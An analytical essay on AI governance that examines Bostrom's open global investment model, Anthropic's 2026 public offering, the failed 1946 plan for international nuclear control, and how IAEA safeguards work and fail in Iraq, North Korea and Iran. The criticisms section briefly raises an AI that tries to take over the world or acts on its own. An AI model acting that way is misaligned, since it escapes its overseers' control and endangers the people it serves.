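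Whether competition or a clear leader is better depends on which danger worries one most. If AGI is much like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, and it also prevents one company from becoming too powerful. But if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, the leader needs to be able to pause and test its work without losing the race, which is easier when nobody is close behind.

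OGI-1 is also much less cooperative than it first appears. Bostrom mentions that the United States could license only the chosen company, press other countries to ban competing projects, and use its influence over the chip supply chain against those that refused. Foreigners could buy shares in the chosen company, but their own AI companies might be forced to stop competing with it.

OGI-N avoids that coercion but leaves the race in place. Foreign shareholding could make the race a little safer by reducing enmity, in the 2013 race model's sense, because people mind a rival's success less when they own part of it. But dividends do not protect a state from a neighbour's army. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, and hopes only that it would make them less hurried.

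### The inequality comparison

Bostrom answers the complaint that shareholding favours the rich by comparing OGI with an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. To calculate it, one ranks people from poorest to richest and plots their cumulative share of the total. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B.

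For the national project, he assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The region under the curve is a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, which gives a coefficient of about 0.96.

No standard database gives a Gini coefficient for worldwide share ownership, so Bostrom estimates it. The coefficient for all wealth is about 0.89, and shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of wealth. He therefore suggests 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. On that estimate, OGI would be slightly more equal than the national project.

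The calculation for the national project applies to any group that shares the project equally among its members. The coefficient is one minus the group's share of the world's population.

| Who owns the project | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| All Americans, equally | 0.96 |
| Investors, in line with current share ownership | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| All Chinese citizens, equally (about 17% of humanity) | 0.83 |
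| Everyone in the world, equally | 0 |

By this measure, any group of countries with more than a tenth of the world's population could match or beat global shareholding by dividing the project equally among its citizens. The comparison therefore counts against an American national project but not against a multilateral one. Bostrom accepts that arrangements more inclusive than OGI are conceivable, but objects that they are unlikely to happen.

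The coefficient also ignores how many countries have a stake. This matters in the Chinese case, because few people elsewhere would consider a Chinese state project more inclusive than a company in which they could buy shares. The coefficient also measures who owns the project, which may differ from who benefits. Bostrom expects taxes on profits to pay for public services in many countries, and competition between companies to pass some of the gains to customers. Both would help people who own no shares, though a national project could also share its gains abroad.

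The figure is also a poor measure of control, because some shares carry a thousand votes and many savers hold shares through funds that vote for them. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares these managers to elected representatives.

### Doubts about a new international project

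Bostrom doubts that states could set up a joint AGI project in time. Treaties are slow, and the leading companies would have little reason to support an organisation designed to overtake them. The project would need enormous public funding, and its structure would be untested, whereas company law is long established. Staff from nearly 200 countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make it very hard to prevent the theft of model weights. He raises similar doubts about projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a satellite network.

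He also points out that a joint project would not by itself end the race. States would have to agree to close their own projects and ban private ones, and he sees little sign that they would.

Bostrom also argues that foreigners can rely more on owning shares in an American company than on a treaty with the United States. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the foreign partners then have no remedy in American courts. Bostrom gives the example of Britain, which had a wartime agreement that atomic cooperation would continue after victory. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Shareholders have more protection because the constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, and foreigners can sue. But this protection is weakest for investors from rival states, who matter most to his argument. As he acknowledges, American law has allowed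 the government to freeze or seize foreign assets in a security crisis, and a rival state's holdings would be an obvious target.

Most of these doubts apply to a body that would build or own AI. An inspectorate would not have to keep up with the leading companies or raise hundreds of billions of dollars, although it would still have to guard secrets. Bostrom accepts this distinction and considers OGI compatible with international standards, monitoring and enforcement, and even with arms control treaties. But he warns that an agency like the IAEA could take many years or decades to develop and might still lack speed, technical skill and the power to enforce its rules. He would therefore let international rules develop around the companies instead of waiting for the rules to be in place.

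Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its own programmes for a joint intergovernmental project than for an American company, even if China could own as much of the company as anyone else. If safety ever required a single worldwide project, the choice of host could then matter more than the efficiency of company law.

### Criticisms and replies

One reader of the paper's online version doubted that the model could work outside countries with strong property rights, and asked what would happen if a Chinese company took the lead. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version of OGI would by definition give investors reliable protection, so weak law makes that version less likely but no less desirable. This is logically sound, but it weakens his case for OGI, which rests largely on the model being practical.

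Others thought the model did too little. One reader objected that it would let companies do as they like and had no answer to a company, or an AI, that tried to take over the world. Bostrom replied that governments would regulate the companies, perhaps very closely, and that an AI acting on its own is a problem for every governance model. Another reader worried that the people who build a superintelligence could make it serve them at the expense of everyone else, including other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials also abuse their positions, so one would need a reason to think companies are worse. That is fair as a comparison with a government project, but it leaves shareholders without protection, because a right to dividends is of little use if insiders secretly control the system that runs the company.

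A third reader opposed building AGI at all, even if the odds of humanity surviving were 99 to 1 in its favour. Bostrom agreed that OGI is the wrong model for anyone who wants to stop AGI completely. He added that he thought developers were more likely to succeed in aligning AI (making it act as people intend) than anyone was to shut it down.

Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that OGI would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that these people had acted under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He added that governments could still tax them more, for instance with an extra ten percentage points on incomes above a trillion dollars.

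Another reader warned that investors in an AI company lose money if they campaign for rules that lower its value, and come under social pressure to stay quiet. This is a serious problem for OGI because it relies on influential shareholders to defend companies against governments. Shareholders who would lose money from nationalisation may also lose money from an expensive safety rule. If foreign governments held large stakes, the same conflict of interest could weaken their support for international limits.

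Investment can also speed up the race by giving companies more to spend. One reader suggested that governments buy only existing shares from other investors, so that the purchase doesn't directly fund faster development. Governments would still have an interest in a high share price.

### Anthropic's public offering as a test

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it met some of the conditions of OGI and clearly failed others. The sale let individual investors buy directly into a company of this kind for the first time (Randall, *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, and small investors in Singapore were among those who rushed to trade the stock (Lim, *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation whose mission is to develop AI responsibly for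 humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

Anthropic's IPO lacked the openness to rivals that OGI called for. Banks turned away orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing American rules on trade in defence products, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026). The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026) had reported similar exclusions in June, when SpaceX went public. OGI was supposed to give Chinese investors a reason to want an American company to succeed, but these exclusions kept them from taking part.

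Investors from friendly countries did not do especially well either. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that placed orders received nothing, and the allocation strongly favoured Americans and left out most Europeans, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026). Some large business partners had a separate route. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, bought about $1 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

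Buyers also received very little control. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic has five classes of share, and the public could buy only one. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything that shareholders decide, so the public's shares can never carry more than 49.9%. A separate trust, which has no claim on the profits, elects most of the board. The company warned in its prospectus that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

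With seven people holding half the votes, the Gini coefficient for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96, even if the public's shares were spread around the world like shares in general. That is about as unequal as the American national project that OGI was meant to improve on.

Yet this structure partly follows Bostrom's own advice. He had noted that founders avoid going public partly because they fear losing control, and suggested using several share classes to address this. The trust could count as the stronger corporate governance he asked for. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic also put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which resembles the charitable ownership Bostrom hoped for, although he wanted independent organisations to hold the shares. But terms that persuade a company to go public may leave outside investors with a financial stake but no influence.

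The other part of the test is the government's conduct, which has been far from the regular assurances that Bostrom wanted American leaders to give. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the commerce department restricted exports of two models, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer until the government relented, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

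The courts gave Bostrom's argument more support. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in August a federal court ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation. So a company could use American law to defend itself against the American government, much as he had predicted. However, the export restrictions exposed a gap in his argument. The government took nobody's shares, but it cut off customers around the world from the product, and foreign shareholders had no say.

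### A change of view or of expectations

Bostrom presents OGI as a second-best option. He says people should still favour voluntary cooperation by all humanity whenever there is an opportunity, and he can easily imagine coming to prefer another model. This suggests that his aims have not changed since 2014, but that he now expects less of states. His worries about the security of a joint project also go back to 2014.

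But feasibility is only part of the explanation, because his preference for property rights over treaties, and for two vetoes over one, would still apply if states were eager to cooperate. The common good principle has also become less demanding in practice, since OGI lets investors profit first and relies on taxes, charity and cheap products to spread the benefits to everyone else.

In his next paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reconsiders slower progress, one of the benefits he had claimed for collaboration. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who will all die if nothing changes. In the simplest calculation, successful AI raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years, so someone with forty years left would gain on average even if the chance of extinction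 were 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the best choice of timing in his models is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for weeks or months to make it safe.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. But the paper is not Bostrom's final judgment. In the preamble, Bostrom explains that he left out the perspective that gives priority to preventing extinction, which was central to his 2014 book. He later wrote in the online discussion that he would not endorse the paper's narrower perspective all things considered.

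Even so, the paper matters for OGI, because a late pause is useful only if rivals also pause or are too far behind to catch up. A market of several competing companies guarantees neither. Following that timetable would require either the single dominant company of OGI-1 or an agreement that rivals could verify.

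## The 1946 plan for international ownership of nuclear technology

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon. This was the kind of international project to run a dangerous technology that Bostrom thinks states could not set up in time. The proposal reached a vote at the United Nations but had failed by early 1947.

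### From Bohr to the State Department

The idea of international control predates the first nuclear test. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate before an arms race began. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr wanted a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how international control would work. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but their meeting mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

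Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, reached a similar view that September. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years and suggested open science and international inspections. The State Department adopted a version of this approach only in December 1945. By then the secretary of state, James Byrnes, had found that having the bomb did not make the Soviets easier to negotiate with. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission the same month.

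The United States now needed something to propose there. A committee under Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, asked five consultants to study the problem. David Lilienthal, who had run a government-owned electricity company, chaired the group. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, did most of the drafting. The others were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in about seven weeks.

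### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious solution they had started from: banning atomic bombs, letting each country run its own nuclear industry, and sending inspectors to check.

Their main reason was that making nuclear fuel is mostly the same process as making a nuclear explosive, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were checking, and few experts that good would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith. Any country that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

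### How international ownership would reveal a violation

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run all the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that could supply a bomb. Only the authority could research atomic explosives.

If only the Authority may mine uranium, an undeclared mine found by a survey team is itself a violation. Nobody has to trace the ore to prove what it is for, as they would if states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors would still search for hidden mines and plants, but Barnard and colleagues thought a secret programme covering every step from ore to bomb would be too large to hide.

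The plan was feasible in theory because producing atomic energy required uranium. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Bostrom later imagined a similar world, in which nuclear weapons are easy to make.

States and companies could still do research, use radioactive materials in medicine, and run some power stations under licence. The consultants relied on "denaturing" the fuel for these power stations, which meant mixing it with another form of the same element so that it would be useless in a bomb. They admitted that a skilled country could reverse this. Critics attacked this weakness within weeks, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing never worked as hoped. Without it, the Authority would have had to run or closely watch far more of the industry than the consultants had planned.

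The Authority would do its own research because the line between safe and dangerous activities could change. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. This part of the plan seems especially relevant to AI, where an inspector without frontier expertise would soon be out of date.

The plan also had to protect states if the agreement broke down. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country where it was located, so Barnard and colleagues wanted its plants and stockpiles spread among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others could seize the ones on theirs to avoid falling behind. The plan would give states a warning and a chance to respond, but it could not guarantee that nobody would build a bomb.

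### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made his own changes to the proposal. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
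| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Uranium mining | The Authority does it | Private firms keep a larger role | States keep control |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at a later stage, with no date set | The US gives them up once controls and punishments work | The US destroys them within three months |
| Response to violations | Other states see the danger signal and decide what to do | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes violations under its own law; the Security Council veto remains |

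Baruch's best-known change was to insist that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto a violator's punishment, which could include war. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

For Moscow, this meant that a majority of other states could authorise an attack on the Soviet Union, which could expect to be outvoted. Delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

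Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the clause was also pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's permission. They seem to have been right that removing the veto would have added little to enforcement, and the proposal gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. But Baruch had told the public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to give it up.

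### Who would have to go first

The order of steps, which Baruch inherited from the consultants, was a more serious problem. They had proposed that the United States release its knowledge in instalments and keep making bombs until some later stage. They assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed partway, and the Soviet government could read that assurance too.

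Baruch made the imbalance worse by starting with a survey of raw materials, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could collect the information and then decline to continue.

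Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, because it in effect asked the United States to take the greater risk first. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs and then trust a system of control that barely existed. According to OSTI, an office of the US energy department, it was also demobilising its army, and its leaders feared the Soviet troops in Europe.

The two sides argued for six months without getting closer on this point. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, persuaded Stalin to accept permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The cables between them appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway. The concession was smaller than it looked, because the inspection bodies would have operated within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. A Soviet scientific adviser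 had also recently warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether.

At the end of December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not get the plan adopted, because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. Wide membership had brought the plan support, but the plan needed a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union.

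### Explanations of the failure

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Molotov said much the same to the General Assembly in October 1946, but his speech is weak evidence of his motives because both governments were using the talks for propaganda. The behaviour of the American negotiators is better evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

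Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, because Stalin's determination to have a bomb may have rested partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

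Secrecy made agreement even harder. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and others thought it would take far less time, but secrecy rules kept them from properly challenging his estimate. Truman believed Groves, so there seemed to be little risk in letting the talks fail. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

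American officials might have been more cautious if they had compared the cost of their project with the size of the Soviet economy. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, has pointed out that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the project's total cost. Officials also overestimated American strength. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

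Events outside the talks also caused mistrust. The American and Soviet governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran when news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. Monitoring was a deeper problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it Soviet weaknesses, and Stalin regarded that as a danger in itself.

Domestic politics mattered mostly because it shaped the American offer. Truman picked Baruch to satisfy Congress and soon regretted it. Scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or the military should run the American nuclear programme. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

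Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better-informed and more careful policymaking would have saved the plan. Success would probably have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power on both sides, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

This seems right, and it makes Baruch less important than he appears in many accounts. Under the consultants' original plan, the Soviet Union would still have had to admit foreign geologists while the United States kept its bombs. A fairer order of steps would have removed one good reason for the Soviet Union to refuse, but Stalin had other reasons for refusing.

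### Two lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a crisis can briefly make radical proposals acceptable. The strongest evidence is that people like General Groves supported the plan. In January 1946 he told Congress that if atomic weapons were to exist, America must have "the best, the biggest and the most". In March he signed the letter recommending the consultants' report to Byrnes. A few months earlier, it would have been hard to imagine him endorsing international ownership of his own factories.

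However, the bomb arrived at the end of a world war, while governments were already creating the UN and other new institutions, so we cannot tell from this one case how much of the openness came from the bomb. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to build. Bohr and Bush had proposed international control before Hiroshima, and the shock got their ideas considered but not adopted.

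Timing may have mattered too. The consultants did not start work until January 1946, and by the middle of that year Truman had largely lost interest. This one episode weakly suggests that anyone who hopes an AI disaster will make an ambitious agreement possible should have the text ready beforehand. But a disaster might instead push governments toward secrecy and national control, as the spy scandal did in 1946.

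Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that a plan which locks in one country's technological lead will not look fair to its rivals. That is plausible, but the events of 1946 cannot prove it, because Stalin might have rejected even a perfectly balanced plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is also a counterexample, since most other countries joined it even though it preserved the lead of five nuclear states.

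A narrower version fits both cases better. A rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept a freeze, but a state that doesn't expect to catch up may accept one in return for something else. The Soviet Union was three years from its first bomb when it declined Baruch's offer. China is in a similar position with AI, as its developers are closing the gap with the American leaders. This counts against OGI-1, the single-company version of Bostrom's model, which could require China to accept a freeze.

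A smaller gap between developers could also help, because two developers at a similar level can make similar concessions at the same time. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so almost any first step favoured one side. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power among the conditions that might have made a deal possible, though this too is a guess about what could have happened.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a broader conclusion, suggesting that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. One failed negotiation does show how hard it is to get rivals to accept a monopoly. But it doesn't show how well the monopoly would have worked, and it doesn't answer the consultants' objection to inspection. When states founded the IAEA in 1957, they left nuclear industries in national hands and relied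 on the kind of inspection that the consultants had rejected as inadequate on its own.

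## How the nuclear inspection system works and where it fails

After the 1946 plan failed, governments stopped trying to put the world's nuclear industry under one owner and settled for a trade. Most states promise not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors check. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the states that already have weapons promise to work towards giving them up.

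### The bargain after 1946

President Eisenhower proposed the first part of this trade in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity. That agency became the IAEA, though the shared stock of uranium stayed small. The IAEA's Statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes.

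States shared nuclear technology before the rules were strict, and this helped India develop a nuclear explosive. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use. Safeguards, the IAEA's checks on states' declarations about nuclear material, at first covered only particular items, such as an imported reactor, so a state could build other facilities that were not inspected.

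The NPT, in force since 1970, closed that gap for the states that joined. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

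The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, and the IAEA carries out the inspections. The agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, decides by vote whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board can withdraw the agency's help and suspend a member's privileges, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and it is not obliged to act.

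### From declaration to inspection

A state under full safeguards first declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. It also sends the IAEA the designs of new plants, so inspectors can work out in advance where someone might remove material. Under the original rule, a state could wait to send the designs until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the plant. The IAEA now asks for them as soon as the state decides to build.

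The operator of each plant then measures all the nuclear material there and lists its type, form, quantity and location (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors count items, weigh some of them and take samples. Between visits, cameras record what happens, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. This gives inspectors what they call "continuity of knowledge", which means they don't have to remeasure material if they can show that nobody has touched it. If the cameras stop recording, inspectors have to measure the material again, and they may never be able to account for the gap.

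The closer nuclear material is to being usable in a bomb, the smaller the amount that matters and the sooner inspectors should notice a loss. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb.

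| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

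The detection goals come from an older edition of the IAEA's glossary and apply where the agency has not ruled out secret activities. The middle column assumes that the state already has the plants it needs and has tested the other parts of the bomb. Such a state could turn stolen plutonium into bomb components in less than the one-month detection goal. Meeting the goals would therefore give useful warning only against states that have not finished these preparations.

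Material accounting works like a bank statement. Take an imaginary plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. It starts the year with 50 kg, adds 800 kg and ships out 780 kg, so it should have 70 kg left. The operator measures 64 kg. The missing 6 kg is called "material unaccounted for":

(50 + 800 − 780) − 64 = 6 kg

No plant can measure plutonium perfectly. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1% of the year's throughput, roughly what the IAEA expects at such plants. That is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If the errors are normally distributed, a plant from which no plutonium was diverted would still show a gap of 6 kg or more in over a fifth of years.

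To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has been stolen, inspectors must ignore any discrepancy below about 13 kg. They would then catch a theft of 8 kg only 26% of the time. A theft would have to be about 26 kg, enough for three bombs, for them to have a 95% chance of catching it. At a plant a tenth of the size, the measurement error would be only 0.8 kg, and they would almost certainly notice 8 kg missing. Accounting is therefore weakest at the largest plants, where cameras, seals and frequent checks have to compensate. The glossary lists hiding a theft within the measurement error as a known method of concealment.

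Accounting also cannot find material that a state never declared. To address this, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement, in 1997. States that accept it let inspectors into more places and report on more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, which basic safeguards do not cover.

The IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with outside information. Krawec describes a database that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, which analysts then check by hand. If a state has the Additional Protocol in force and nothing looks wrong, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Otherwise it can draw that conclusion only about the material the state declared.

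When something looks wrong, the agency asks the state to explain, and the director general reports to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, the Statute requires it to inform the Security Council. Governments can delay this procedure at many points, and they often have reasons to.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was an NPT member, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha. The declared material was where it should have been, but Iraq was running a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site and at plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began a rushed effort to extract highly enriched uranium for a bomb from reactor fuel that the agency was monitoring.

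Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them far wider rights to search. Until then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had failed to detect it and had not used all its legal powers. Full safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, and the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites. But it had grown used to checking whether declarations were accurate, but not whether they were complete, and it had little information about where else to look.

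Enforcement worked in Iraq, but the country had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, and no treaty can reproduce those conditions. The more lasting result was the Additional Protocol, although a state with something to hide can decline it.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. It declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, and satellite images showed two sites that might hold waste from the separation. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

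The Board found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council within weeks. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, but China opposed sanctions. The United States then negotiated its own deal in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze.

The deal collapsed after eight years, when the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared in January 2003 that it had left the NPT, and tested its first bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions after the test, when they could punish North Korea but no longer stop it from getting the bomb. North Korea is still a standing item on the Board's agenda, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) illustrates.

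The North Korean case was nearly the reverse of the Iraqi one. Detection of the plutonium worked well, and the agency had the legal right to ask for access. The withdrawal clause was a weakness, because it let a state gain technology as a member and then leave. But the main failure was enforcement. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and the United States had to consider that North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

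### Iran up to November 2026

Iran's case is harder to classify because it has involved some failure at every stage. Its secret enrichment work became public in 2002, and the Board first reported it to the Security Council in 2006. Iran agreed with six powers in 2015 to limit its enrichment and accept extra inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

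Inspectors could still track Iran's declared material until June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At most 60% of the total, or 264.5 kg, was uranium-235, which equals 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. News reports such as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) therefore describe the stockpile as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

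Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and Iran had given no technically credible explanation for them since 2019, according to Newsday. Western officials suspected that the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance and concluded that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material.

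Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work and left Iran. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, agreed new inspection procedures with the agency in September, and cancelled them in November. In a letter in February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel began a second campaign of attacks later that month, on 28 February.

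The agency no longer knows where the uranium is. In early 2026 it had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

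*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, but they had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months. Iran may not be able to exploit this gap quickly, since the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

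Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is to blame. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He is partly right, since the bombing interrupted ongoing inspections. Iran also has a military reason not to reveal what survived. But the agency maintains that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and Iran has also withheld information about undamaged sites.

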